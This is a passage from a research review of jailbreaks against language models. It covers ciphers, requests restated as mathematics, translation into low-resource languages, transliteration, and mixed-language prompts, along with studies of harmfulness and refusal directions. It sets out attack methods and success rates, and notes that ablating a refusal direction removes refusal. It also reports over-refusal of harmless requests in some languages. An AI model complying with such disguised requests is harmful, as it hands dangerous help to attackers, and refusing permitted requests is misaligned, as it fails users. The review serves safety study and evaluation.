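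The researchers varied the difficulty of the codes to see how each model's responses changed, and classified the failed attacks on Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini at each level. With easy codes, the models understood the requests and often refused. As the codes got harder, refusals fell to zero and harmful answers at first became more common. With the hardest codes, the models produced jumbled or useless text, and the attack success rate also fell to zero.

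The harder the code, the lower the models also scored on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. The researchers therefore proposed that translating to and from the code uses up computation that a model would otherwise use to recognize harm, which they call computational overload. They contrast this with mismatched generalization, but their results fit both explanations. An easy code leaves the text close to ordinary English, so it takes less computation to read and also looks more like the text in safety training.

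The study also concludes that more capable models are more vulnerable to this attack. That conclusion rests on a smaller experiment with 35 requests and six tries each, and the main results fit it less well. The attack's success rate was highest against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it was lower against Claude 3 Opus than against the less capable Haiku after the same number of tries. It was also lower against GPT-4o than against GPT-4o mini, even with slightly more tries against GPT-4o.

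*Three Minds, One Legend* (2025) avoids some of the differences between models by testing one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at two levels of ability: with and without its reasoning mode, in which it works through a problem before answering. With each increase in cipher difficulty, the model recovered fewer requests in both modes, while the attack success rate rose and then fell. With reasoning on, the peak was higher, at over 65%, and came at a harder level. Reasoning may have helped the model refuse at the easiest level, but it made the attack more successful at every harder level.

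*MetaCipher* (2025), which tested 12 models with 21 ciphers and 520 harmful requests, seems to contradict this. Attacks succeeded clearly less often on all but one of the reasoning models than on the models without reasoning, but these models differ in much more than whether they reason, including their safety training. For every model without reasoning, more than 93% of requests succeeded with at least one of the ciphers. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most resistant model, 45% did. If each cipher had an independent 3% chance of success on a request, 21 ciphers would be enough to reach 45%.

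### Deciphering a text without acting on it

All these attacks are meant to get an answer to the hidden request, whereas Maskey and colleagues asked models only to decipher the text. They treated harmful instructions and harmful answers separately, and for each of nine ciphers they used 78 harmless texts, 100 harmful instructions and 100 harmful answers. They measured how much less accurately a model deciphered harmful text than harmless text, and took the difference as a sign of refusal rather than counting refusals directly.

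Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o were the best at reading the ciphers. The table gives the share of texts they deciphered exactly. The Atbash cipher reverses the alphabet, so A becomes Z.

| Model and cipher | Harmless texts | Harmful instructions | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Caesar | 99% | 64% | 78% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Atbash | 90% | 58% | 56% |
| GPT-4o, Caesar | 90% | 76% | 95% |
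| GPT-4o, Morse | 86% | 86% | 89% |

The study counts it as over-refusal when a model deciphers harmful instructions less well than harmless text, but counts the same drop for harmful answers in the model's favor. By this standard, Claude over-refused but also withheld some harmful text. GPT-4o did less of both, and it deciphered harmful answers in the Caesar cipher and Morse code at least as well as harmless text. The same model can look better or worse depending on whether a test includes harmful instructions, harmful answers or both.

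Accuracy is an imperfect measure of refusal. In the Caesar cipher, the average character-by-character similarity between Claude's output and the correct text fell from 1.00 for harmless texts to 0.70 for harmful instructions. Refusing about a third of the requests would cause a drop of roughly that size. In Atbash, similarity fell only from 0.99 to 0.92. Most of Claude's lost accuracy there probably came from small spelling errors, which exact-match scoring counts as failures, just as it does refusals. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large could barely read any of the ciphers, so their results provide almost no evidence about safety.

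### Requests restated as mathematics

A request can also change form without any characters to decode. In *Exposing LLM Safety Gaps Through Mathematical Encoding*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) used a helper model to restate harmful requests as problems in set theory, formal logic or quantum mechanics. For comparison, they used simple rules that added mathematical notation but kept the original wording. They tested eight models on 159 requests from the public collection HarmBench and 100 from JailbreakBench, with GPT-5 Nano as the only judge.

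| Form of the request | Success rate: HarmBench | Success rate: JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 10.0% | 7.1% |
| Added notation | 11.0% | 8.8% |
| Restated as mathematics | 46.3% | 55.9% |

Mathematical symbols alone had almost no effect on average. The figures for added notation come from only four of the eight models, but restatement succeeded for about 56% of the HarmBench requests on those four, so the choice of models doesn't explain the gap between the two methods.

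Claude 3.7 Sonnet shows the contrast most clearly. On HarmBench, it gave harmful answers to 10.7% of the plain requests, at most 3.1% of those with notation added around the original wording, and 51% to 57% of those restated without that wording.

The researchers acknowledge that the restated prompts were also longer and more complex, so the depth of the restatement may not account for the whole gap. The two kinds of prompt came with different instructions as well. The study tested only harmful requests, so its results can't be used to calculate a harm gap. Restatement is a looser change than a cipher because no rule reverses it exactly, and some restated problems may have lost part of the original request or made it milder.

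Newer models were not always safer than older ones. On HarmBench, GPT-5 gave harmful answers to 2.5% of the plain requests and to between 13% and 32% of those restated in mathematical terms, depending on the branch of mathematics. For the older GPT-4o mini, the rates were 12.6% and between 50% and 60%. GPT-5's rate reached 52% on JailbreakBench. Gemini 3 Flash was at least as vulnerable on HarmBench as its predecessor, Gemini 2.0 Flash, in two of the three branches.

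### Do failures concentrate at intermediate difficulty?

Several of these studies suggest the same pattern. Models read and refuse simple ciphers, cannot read very hard ones, and give the most harmful answers somewhere between. A simple formula shows how this could happen:

h = r × a

Here r is the chance that the model recovers the request, a is the chance that it then gives a harmful answer, and h = ra is the chance of a harmful answer overall. If harder ciphers lower r but raise a, h can peak at intermediate difficulty. In an invented example, an easy cipher with r = 1 and a = 0.05 gives h = 0.05, a harder one with r = 0.8 and a = 0.6 gives h = 0.48, and a nearly unreadable one with r = 0.05 and a = 0.9 gives h = 0.045. A model that is better at deciphering will keep r high for harder ciphers, so the peak will move toward them, as it did for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning on.

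Handa and colleagues measured both decoding and harmful answers, so their results for GPT-4o offer a partial test.

| Form | Requests decoded | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Base64 | 100% | 10% |
| ROT13 | 98% | 24% |
| Invented word cipher | 98% | 40% |
| Letters of each word reversed | 94% | 40% |
| Leetspeak | 92% | 24% |
| Upside-down letters | 72% | 30% |
| Invented grid cipher | 42% | 36% |
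| Letters shifted along the keyboard | 6% | 16% |

The form that GPT-4o was worst at decoding (at the bottom of the table) produced fewer harmful answers than most, which fits the pattern. But among the five forms that it decoded more than 90% of the time, the rate of harmful answers ranged from 10% to 40%. Decoding difficulty can't explain much of that range, but familiarity might, because the three forms common on the internet (Base64, ROT13 and leetspeak) had lower rates than the two uncommon or invented ones. Mismatched generalization predicts this difference if safety training covers the common forms.

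The formula fails for the keyboard cipher, where h is larger than r, which the formula does not allow. Either GPT-4o recovered the gist of some requests without decoding them exactly, or the judge counted some harmless answers as harmful.

Handa and colleagues also combined the word cipher with a second cipher. In the most successful combination, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 78% of the requests, nearly twice the rate for either cipher alone. It decoded 92% of the requests in that combination. In a combination it could not decode at all, it gave harmful answers to 8%. The other three models rarely decoded two layers, and adding the second cipher led to no similar increase in their harmful answers.

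Rivasseau (2026), in *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning*, reports that models refuse harmful requests when the cipher is below a certain level of difficulty, which differs from model to model. But in *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning*, the attack success rate for Gemini models kept rising as the codes became easier. Requests restated as mathematics don't fit on a scale of decoding difficulty, because every symbol in them is legible. They are hard because the model has to connect an abstract problem with the act it stands for.

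### The newest commercial models

Most of the models in these studies are now one or more generations old. We can't tell from the formula whether their successors are safer, because better reading raises r and better safety training lowers a. For Base64, the change from GPT-4 to GPT-4o suggests that safety training can outweigh the effect of better reading, but Base64 is a single well-known target, and people can always invent new ciphers.

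Developers report encouraging overall safety results for more recent models, but these results combine many kinds of attack, so a model could improve on them and still be weak against an unfamiliar cipher. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the model responded more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests, some from real use and some from people trying to break the model. It also reports fewer unnecessary refusals of harmless requests. Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Claude Fable 5.1, which it protects with separate classifiers that still block some harmless uses. Both companies have since released newer versions, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

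## Do models still refuse when a request is translated?

Translating a request is easier than encoding or enciphering it, because anyone can paste it into a translation program and send the result, with no key or decoding instructions. In 2023, this often got around a model's safety training. Later tests have given conflicting results, partly because they used different models, languages and definitions of failure.

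### The first results

Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, found that translating harmful requests into low-resource languages could get around GPT-4's safeguards. Souly and colleagues later questioned the paper's success rate for Scots Gaelic. Translation weakened refusal, but it was less clear how often an attacker would have got usable help.

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) introduced MultiJail, a test of 315 English requests, each translated into nine other languages, in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*. The low-resource languages are Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, the medium-resource ones are Arabic, Korean and Thai, and the high-resource ones are English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese. Unsafe responses were about three times as common in the low-resource languages as in the high-resource ones. Mismatched generalization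 predicts this result if a model learns enough Swahili in pretraining to answer a request but learns to refuse mainly in English.

### MultiJail on newer models

In *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) reran MultiJail on 13 models and collected 81,900 responses. A judge considered 24.5% of responses unsafe in the low-resource languages and 22.2% in the high-resource ones. This gap of 2.3 percentage points is much smaller than the threefold difference found earlier.

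| Model | Low-resource minus high-resource unsafe rate (points) |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | +17.4 |
| EXAONE 3.5-7.8B | +9.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +8.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +2.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +0.04 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.3 |
| o4-mini | −0.5 |
| Llama 4 | −1.1 |
| Kimi K2 | −1.5 |
| Qwen 3 | −1.5 |

The top three models account for all of the average difference. The other ten have an average gap of about −0.2 points, so using a low-resource rather than a high-resource language made almost no difference for most of these models.

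Lee and colleagues write that all the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have gaps within 1 point of zero, but their figure for Gemini 3 Pro is +2.8. They describe the models as releases from 2025 and 2026, although Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 date from 2024. They also report that the overall difference of 2.3 points is not statistically significant (p = 0.24), which is hard to reconcile with the size of the test. If the responses were independent and divided equally among the languages, the difference would be more than six standard errors from zero. Responses to the same request are not independent, so the true uncertainty is larger, but the p-value must be based on far fewer cases than 81,900.

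A model with a gap near zero may be equally unsafe in both groups of languages. Because MultiJail has no matched harmless requests, it can't show whether a model that refuses in Javanese has recognized the harm.

### Models that are least safe in English

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, used MultiJail for a much larger experiment. (This is a different team from the one behind the homoglyph study.) They tested 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, mostly smaller and cheaper ones such as GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. They ran most models at four levels of output randomness, giving 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every request ten times in every language, producing 1.9 million responses in total. GPT-5.2 judged the responses, and two human evaluators agreed with its safe-or-unsafe verdicts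 on 93% and 97% of a sample of 300.

English was the least safe of the ten languages for 22 of the 61 configurations: all 16 of xAI's Grok configurations, all four of DeepSeek's and two of Anthropic's five. Different settings of the same model behave much alike, so counting each model once is fairer and gives 6 of 16. OpenAI's models mostly followed the older pattern, with their highest unsafe rates in Swahili or Javanese.

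The Grok models gave unsafe responses to 22.0% of requests in English, 15.4% in Javanese, 14.7% in Swahili and 12.3% in Bengali. Zhang and colleagues checked whether poor comprehension explained the lower rates. They used GPT-4.1 mini to identify responses in which Grok had failed to understand the language. It flagged about 2% of responses, and excluding these changed each rate by less than one percentage point. But the check counted any refusal of a harmful request as a sign of understanding, so it would have missed refusals caused by poor comprehension.

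They repeated the test with XSafety, another multilingual set of requests. English was again the least safe language for 22 configurations, this time out of 53. These included eight more of OpenAI's configurations than before and eight fewer of Grok's. Whether English is a model's least safe language therefore depends partly on the requests in the test.

### Separating the model, the request and the language

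An unsafe answer in Swahili can have several causes. The model may be poorly protected in general, or weak in Swahili in particular. The request may be one that gets through in any language, or its Swahili translation may be faulty. To separate these causes, Zhang and colleagues used item response theory, a method from exam design that estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together. Here the students are configurations, the questions are requests, and a safe response counts as a correct answer:

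P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Zero becomes 50%, for instance, and 2 becomes 88%. The other terms are:

- θ, the safety of the configuration in English;
- δ, how much safer this configuration is in the given language, which is negative if it is less safe there;
- β, how hard it is to respond safely to the request in English;
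- γ, the extra difficulty of the language, which is the same for every request and configuration;
- τ, the extra difficulty of this one request in this one language, on top of γ;
- α, how sharply the request separates safer configurations from less safe ones.

In English, δ, γ and τ are zero by definition. Suppose, as an invented example, that α = 1, θ = 1.5, β = 0 and δ = 0. The chance of a safe response in English is then σ(1.5), or 82%. If γ is 0.3 for Swahili, the chance in Swahili is σ(1.2), or 77%. If τ is also 2 for this request in Swahili, the chance falls to σ(−0.8), or 31%.

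The data alone can't determine all these numbers. If every request were harder in Swahili, the equation would fit equally well with a large γ or with a large τ for every request. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose 40 requests that seemed to behave alike in all languages and held their τ values close to zero. They also assumed that most of the other τ values were small. In simulations, their selection method worked well when some requests were harder in translation and others easier. But when half of the requests were harder and none easier, 60% of the 40 it chose were wrong, slightly worse than picking at random. The finding about English doesn't depend on this step, because it also appears in the raw unsafe rates.

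Zhang and colleagues tested the τ term by fitting the equation with and without it to 80% of the data, then predicting the rest. With τ, the equation gave a safe response a higher probability of safety than an unsafe one 94% of the time, compared with 89% without it. Some failures are therefore specific to particular requests in particular languages, and an average for the language would hide them.

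### How much does translation quality matter?

Bad translations could explain these failures. Native speakers rated all 945 of MultiJail's Chinese, Thai and Bengali translations and found noticeable or serious faults in 106 (11%). One Bengali translation turned a request about hot-wiring a car into a question about warming one up. If a model explains how to warm up a car and the judge marks the answer as unsafe, the test wrongly counts a safety failure.

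Across the whole set, however, translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, and its effect was concentrated in a few extreme cases. The car request produced seven of the 15 largest τ values. Zhang and colleagues report that high values cluster in physical crimes, with theft at the top, but this ranking depends heavily on that one request. Among the 100 largest values, those for theft average 4.0. Without the seven from the car request, the average would be about 2.1, among the lowest of any category.

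Some accurate translations also had extreme values. Native speakers examined 30 of these and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12, such as a reference to a US Social Security number, which has no direct equivalent in some countries.

Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, treat translation quality as a much more important factor. They tested versions of ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Grok in English, Afrikaans, Kiswahili (Swahili), isiXhosa and isiZulu. Sending a translated request as a single message was ineffective. Conversations of several turns often succeeded, but they also did in English, where the rate of harmful responses ranged from 52.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 83.6% for GPT-4o mini. The Kiswahili rates were lower, ranging from 41.8% to 70.9%.

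When native speakers carried out the attacks instead of an automated system, the average success rate across all the languages rose from 59.8% to 75.8%. The gain was 20.0 points in Afrikaans, 12.7 in isiZulu, 12.3 in isiXhosa and only 1 in Kiswahili. These four gains average 11.5 points, so the overall rise of 16 points is not their simple average. Marx and Dunaiski conclude that poor translation had limited the automated attacks. They may be right, but a person can also adapt to the model's replies in ways a program can't, so better translation may not explain the whole increase.

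The two findings are compatible. Zhang and colleagues measured single requests, where a small flaw in the wording may not matter if the meaning survives. A long persuasive conversation has more wording that translation can damage.

### Jailbreaks translated into Korean

In their main experiment, Lee and colleagues from Scale AI and the Korea AI Safety Institute tested how translation affects jailbreaks. They assembled 1,235 requests related to national security and public safety, which experts had written using role play, invented stories and other jailbreak tactics. Professional translators put the requests into Korean. Each request has a harmless counterpart on a similar subject.

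Instead of labeling each answer safe or unsafe, a panel of three models checked it against a list of up to seven harmful points, with weights from 1 to 3 for severity:

score = 100 × (weight of the points present) / (weight of all points on the list)

If a list has three points with weights of 1, 2 and 3, an answer that contains the first two scores 3/6, or 50 out of 100. A refusal scores 0.

On requests with no ties to a particular country, the average score for harmful answers fell by about 10 points from English to Korean, although the researchers had expected it to rise. It fell for 12 of the 14 models, and Mistral Large 3 had the largest drop, 28 points. Replacing American institutions and places with Korean ones lowered scores by about another 4 points.

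The models also refused harmless requests more often in Korean. In the table, "closed" models are available only through their developer's service, while "open" models can be downloaded by anyone.

| Models | Language | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Harm gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | English | 61.2% | 7.0% | 54.2 |
| Closed | Korean | 65.9% | 11.3% | 54.6 |
| Open | English | 23.2% | 4.6% | 18.6 |
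| Open | Korean | 26.5% | 5.9% | 20.6 |

In Korean, the closed models refused about 4 to 5 percentage points more of both harmful and harmless requests, so the gap between the two refusal rates was nearly the same in both languages. The extra refusals were therefore a sign of general caution rather than better recognition of harmful requests.

Refusals explain only part of the lower scores. Among the requests that models did answer, Korean scores were still about 10 points lower on average. The judges were less reliable in Korean than in English, but when people labeled a sample of the answers, Korean scores were lower for all five models in the sample, significantly so for two. The most likely explanation is that the jailbreaks became less effective in translation, since their writers had refined them by trial and error in English against leading American models.

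Lee and colleagues tested this by reducing every request to one or two plain sentences without the jailbreak tactics. The average difference between English and Korean shrank from 10 points to 0.9. Closed models still complied less often in Korean, by 4.5 points on average, while the five open models from outside Korea complied more often, by 6.0 points, consistent with the older research. So for the open models, translation weakened the jailbreaks but made plain requests more likely to succeed, an effect that a test using only jailbreaks would have missed.

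### Languages that the model can barely write

All these models handle Korean well. The largest reported failures come from small open models in languages they can barely use. Dahir (2026), in *SomaliBench Eval*, sent 100 harmful requests to four such models in English and in Somali, with a standing instruction in English to be helpful, harmless and honest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted nearly all the responses into refusals, compliance and unclear output, and Dahir, a native Somali speaker, labeled the few it declined to judge.

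| Model | English: refused | Somali: refused | Somali: complied | Somali: unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 100 | 60 | 10 | 30 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 96 | 25 | 4 | 71 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 7 | 12 | 81 |
| Aya-23-8B | 83 | 5 | 4 | 91 |

Refusal rates fell by 40 to 93 percentage points, but most of the responses that replaced refusals were gibberish, text in the wrong language or answers to a different question. Aya complied with 4 harmful requests in Somali, compared with 17 in English. Of the 30 Somali responses labeled as compliance, only nine were coherent passages mainly in Somali, and Gemma produced all nine.

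Dahir then tried 50 harmless requests in Somali. Gemma gave a helpful answer to 32% of them, Llama and Aya to 2% each, and Qwen to none. Aya refused 34% of the harmless requests, compared with 5% of the harmful ones. The two sets were not matched, so the figures don't properly measure the harm gap, but they give little reason to think that Aya's refusals in Somali depended on whether a request was harmful. Gemma understood Somali best and produced both the most refusals and nearly all the coherent harmful text, which fits the formula h = r × a from the discussion of ciphers.

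The evidence has limits. Dahir translated or verified all the requests, was the only person to label the harmless set, and checked the judge's work. Three of the models were compressed, which may have hurt their Somali more than their English.

Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, reports that Google's commercial model Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful requests in English, but only about 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala, a Nigerian language with around two million speakers. Some of Gemini's answers were clearly harmful, and Faruna documents one in each of the four languages.

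The size of the drop is much less certain. Each language had only 14 requests, so one response changes a rate by about 7 percentage points. The English requests were blunt, while many of those in the other languages were framed as a story, a historical setting or a request to document local culture. Such framing is itself a jailbreak tactic, so the comparison changes both the language and the framing. Faruna also detected refusals mainly by searching for English phrases such as "I cannot", so a Yoruba refusal of 20 words or more would usually have counted as compliance.

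*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on the separate effect of local wording. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful requests into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, then wrote a culturally adapted version of each. In open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, both versions usually produced less than 10% of the internal signal that accompanies refusal in English. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at about 27% for both versions. Adapting the wording usually changed the signal far less than changing the language had. These measurements do not show how often the models refused.

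### Transliteration and mixed languages

In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) tested transliteration and mixed languages alongside ordinary translation. They put 385 harmful requests into 18 languages and sent them to Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B.

After discarding responses that failed an automatic coherence check, they counted any response that was not a refusal as a successful attack. The check covered the text's language, characters and length, but not whether it answered the question, so a fluent reply to a misread request would count as a success.

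With ordinary translation, Llama's average attack success rate was about 8% in high-resource languages such as Spanish and German. The rate reached 97% in Zulu, 98% in Scottish Gaelic and 100% in Yoruba. Aya was less vulnerable in the lowest-resource languages, averaging about 35%, but its rate in Swahili was 95%.

Transliteration had opposite effects in different languages:

| Language and model | Translated | Transliterated |
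|---|---|---|
| Hindi, Llama | 15% | 99% |
| Korean, Aya | 14% | 98% |
| Yoruba, Qwen | 75% | 0% |
| Scottish Gaelic, Qwen | 90% | 0% |

Ifebi and colleagues conclude that vulnerability to transliteration depends on the script. The first two rows support this, since both models refused most requests in the usual script and hardly any in Latin letters. It is unknown how many of the non-refusals gave real help, because romanized Korean is probably also hard for these models to read.

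The last two rows are more suspicious. Yoruba and Scottish Gaelic already use the Latin alphabet, so converting them to Latin letters should barely change them. A fall from 90% to zero is far too large for such a small change and probably comes from a fault in the test, so these results are poor evidence that transliteration makes a model safer.

The researchers mixed languages by leaving most of the request in English and translating only the words that made it harmful. This worked moderately well almost everywhere. The success rate was 82% for Llama and 62% for Aya in Yoruba, and 85% and 62% in Zulu. As with the ASCII-art attack by Jiang and colleagues, it is unclear whether the model understood the disguised words, guessed them from the rest of the sentence or answered a harmless question it had made up.

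A fourth treatment used machine translation to put each request from English into the other language, back into English, and into the other language again. The success rate rose from 14% to 51% for Korean on Aya, and from 15% to 48% for Hindi on Llama. Ifebi and colleagues suggest that the altered phrasing makes harm harder to detect. Repeated machine translation can also remove the harmful meaning from a request, in which case a model would be right to answer it.

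### Why the results differ

Three of these experiments tested Llama-3.1-8B, so its results give some idea of how much depends on the language and the scoring. On MultiJail, its unsafe rate was 17.4 points higher in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. In Yoruba, Ifebi and colleagues counted every coherent response as a successful attack. In Somali, Llama failed to refuse 93% of the requests, but Dahir found substantive compliance in only 12%. Had Dahir counted every response other than a refusal as a success, the Somali results would have looked much like the Yoruba ones. The most alarming figures for small models probably include many answers that would be useless to an attacker.

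Poor comprehension protects larger models less, so they have to rely on refusal. In the MultiJail rerun, refusal had kept pace with comprehension for most of them. But Mistral Large 3, with 675 billion parameters, had a gap of 8.8 points, while Gemma-2-9B had one of 0.7, so size alone doesn't explain the difference. Gemma also refused far more in Somali than other models of its size. Training may matter as much as size, but none of these studies varied it.

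The choice of languages also favors the larger models. Nearly all the reassuring results come from Korean and the languages in MultiJail. MultiJail classes Bengali, Swahili and Javanese as low-resource, but Ifebi and colleagues place Swahili in the third of their four tiers, above Yoruba and Zulu. Igala hardly appears in the data that researchers use. A model that refuses as reliably in Swahili as in English may therefore still refuse much less often in Igala.

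Some results still conflict after allowing for all this. Zhang and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, and no Gemini configuration they tested gave unsafe responses to more than 11.8% of requests across the ten languages. Faruna found that the same model failed to refuse 45% to 65% of requests in the four West African languages. The languages, the storytelling and the keyword search could each explain much of the difference. To find out, someone would have to give Gemini the same plain requests in Igala and in Swahili, along with harmless ones, and have native speakers judge the answers.

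The results of Lee and colleagues are also hard to reconcile. The five open models they tested complied with plain requests more often in Korean than in English, yet four of the five had slightly lower unsafe rates in MultiJail's low-resource languages than in its high-resource ones. Part of the reason may be that the high-resource group mixes English with Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese, so comparing the two groups would partly hide a weakness shared by all languages other than English. The two sets of requests also differ in subject. Zhang and colleagues have no explanation for why Grok was least safe in English, the language in which developers do most of their safety training.

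## Why does a model understand a request and still fail to refuse it?

Mismatched generalization predicts where refusal should fail, but doesn't explain what goes wrong inside the model. Researchers can study this in open models because they can record and change the internal calculations. Nearly all of this work compares languages, so it provides much more evidence about translated requests than about ciphers.

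### Four explanations

When a model answers a harmful request in Swahili that it refuses in English, we can't tell from the answer alone which of at least four possible causes is responsible.

| Explanation | What happens inside the model | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Missing signal | The model does not represent the request as harmful | Harmful and harmless requests look alike internally |
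| Weak signal | The model represents the harm, but too faintly to trigger refusal | Harmful and harmless requests still differ, and strengthening the signal restores refusal |
| Late signal | The model works out the meaning after it has settled whether to refuse | The difference appears only in later stages of processing, or after the answer has begun |
| Format effect | The unusual form changes the model's behavior, whatever the request says | Harmless requests in the same form get different treatment too |

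The explanations can combine, and different ones may hold for different languages. The right fix depends on which ones apply. A model that lacks the signal in a language probably needs more training in that language, while a small adjustment might be enough if the signal is only weak.

### Finding a harmfulness direction

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer it has a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, for every token. The list gives the coordinates of a point in a space with that many dimensions, just as two numbers give a point on a sheet of paper. If harmful requests tend to land in one region of this space and harmless requests in another, the line from the harmless region to the harmful one gives a harmfulness direction.

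The usual method has three steps:

1. Give the model a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, and record its activations h at one layer, usually at the last token of the prompt.
2. Average the activations over each set, which gives a harmful mean and a harmless mean.
3. Subtract the harmless mean from the harmful mean, and scale the result to length 1. Call it v.

To score a new request, researchers project its activations onto v. They multiply each activation by the matching entry of v and add up the products:

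s = h · v

Researchers can also intervene while the model is running. Replacing h with h − (h · v)v removes the direction and makes the score zero. Replacing h with h + λv adds the direction and raises the score by λ.

Here is an invented example with only two activations. Suppose the harmless mean is (1, 2) and the harmful mean is (4, 6). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so v = (0.6, 0.8). Suppose also that the model refuses any request with a score above 5.

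| Request | Activations | Score | Refused? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, in English | (5, 5) | 7.0 | Yes |
| Harmful, in Swahili | (3, 3.5) | 4.6 | No |
| Harmless, in Swahili | (1, 0) | 0.6 | No |

The harmful Swahili request scores 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 3.5 = 4.6. This is far above the harmless request's 0.6 but below the threshold, so the signal is too weak to trigger a refusal. Adding v with λ = 1 raises the two scores to 5.6 and 1.6, and the model now refuses only the harmful request. Removing the direction from the English request leaves (0.8, −0.6), which scores zero, and the model answers it. If the signal were missing, the two Swahili requests would have similar scores, and no value of λ would reliably make the model refuse only the harmful one.

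Studies often summarize the separation between scores as an AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In the example, the AUC for Swahili is 1 even though the model refuses none of the requests, because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores and not on the threshold.

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) showed that removing a single direction from chat models' activations at every layer largely stopped them from refusing harmful requests, and that adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

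Researchers use the terms "harmfulness direction" and "refusal direction" for directions in a model's activations, sometimes ones calculated in the same way. The difference hardly matters in English, since a well-trained model refuses most harmful requests and few others. It matters when a model answers a harmful request, because the activations may indicate harm without leading to refusal. *HARC* (2026) constructs the two directions separately and finds that in Llama-3.1-8B they differ most in the late layers.

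### Harmful requests that score too low

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) ran the most direct test of the weak signal in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*. They gave Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests in each of 23 languages. They grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. The ten high-resource languages each make up more than 1% of it, and the six low-resource ones (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba) each make up less than 0.1%.

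| Model | Harmful refused: high-resource | Harmful refused: medium-resource | Harmful refused: low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6% | 74.4% | 28.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5% | 69.8% | 32.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5% | 92.5% | 70.3% |
| Average | 87.9% | 78.9% | 43.9% |

The researchers then computed one harmfulness direction from all ten high-resource languages. Removing it at the most effective layer cut the refusal rate in those languages to nearly zero in Qwen and below 15% in the other two models, so refusal in those languages depends on this direction.

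The same direction still separated harmful from harmless requests in the low-resource languages. The AUC was above 0.85 for most of these languages and far above chance for all of them, including several in which the model refused less than a quarter of the harmful requests. But harmful requests scored lower on average than they did in high-resource languages. Adding the direction to Qwen's activations raised refusal, which peaked at a larger λ in low-resource languages. All of these results would be expected if the signal were present but weak in low-resource languages.

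The models refused about 1% of harmless requests in high-resource languages and about 10% in low-resource ones. If low-resource languages simply made the models more compliant, this rate would have fallen. Some of the increase may come from errors by the judge, GPT-4o mini, which mistook other responses for refusals more often than it missed real ones. It agreed with people on 92.5% of the 600 responses checked.

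### Correcting the scores with a few examples

If the scores are merely too low, a few examples in a language should be enough to reset the threshold. Aziz and colleagues used this idea to build a correction that leaves the model's parameters unchanged. It uses ten directions, rather than one, to summarize harmfulness in the high-resource languages. A simple classifier then decides whether a request is harmful from its scores on these directions. While the model writes its answer, the method adds the main harmfulness direction if the classifier flagged the request and removes it otherwise.

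The study compared this method with two earlier ones, CAST and AdaSteer, that also alter activations during use. Each method used the same high-resource data plus 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language. The last column of the table shows the harm gap, called selectivity in the study, in percentage points.

| Method | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Harm gap |
|---|---|---|---|
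| No correction | 43.9% | 9.9% | 34.0 |
| CAST | 51.9% | 18.3% | 33.6 |
| AdaSteer | 59.6% | 52.8% | 6.8 |
| Aziz and colleagues | 67.2% | 12.7% | 54.5 |

Neither earlier method improved on the unmodified models. AdaSteer made the models refuse more harmful requests, but it also made them refuse over half of the harmless ones.

The new correction worked unevenly across models. Without any examples in the target language, it raised Qwen's harm gap from 15.3 to 38.6 points and Gemma's from 60.1 to 75.6, but lowered Llama's from 26.6 to 19.0. With the 64 target-language examples, Llama's gap rose to 41.5. So the information was present in Llama, but the threshold taken from high-resource languages was wrong for the target language.

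Even with the examples, the models failed to refuse about a third of the harmful requests. In Gemma, 94% of these failures involved requests that the classifier had wrongly passed as harmless, which better calibration might fix. In Qwen, 68% involved requests that the classifier had correctly flagged, and the model still did not refuse after the method added the direction. Llama's failures were split about evenly between the two types.

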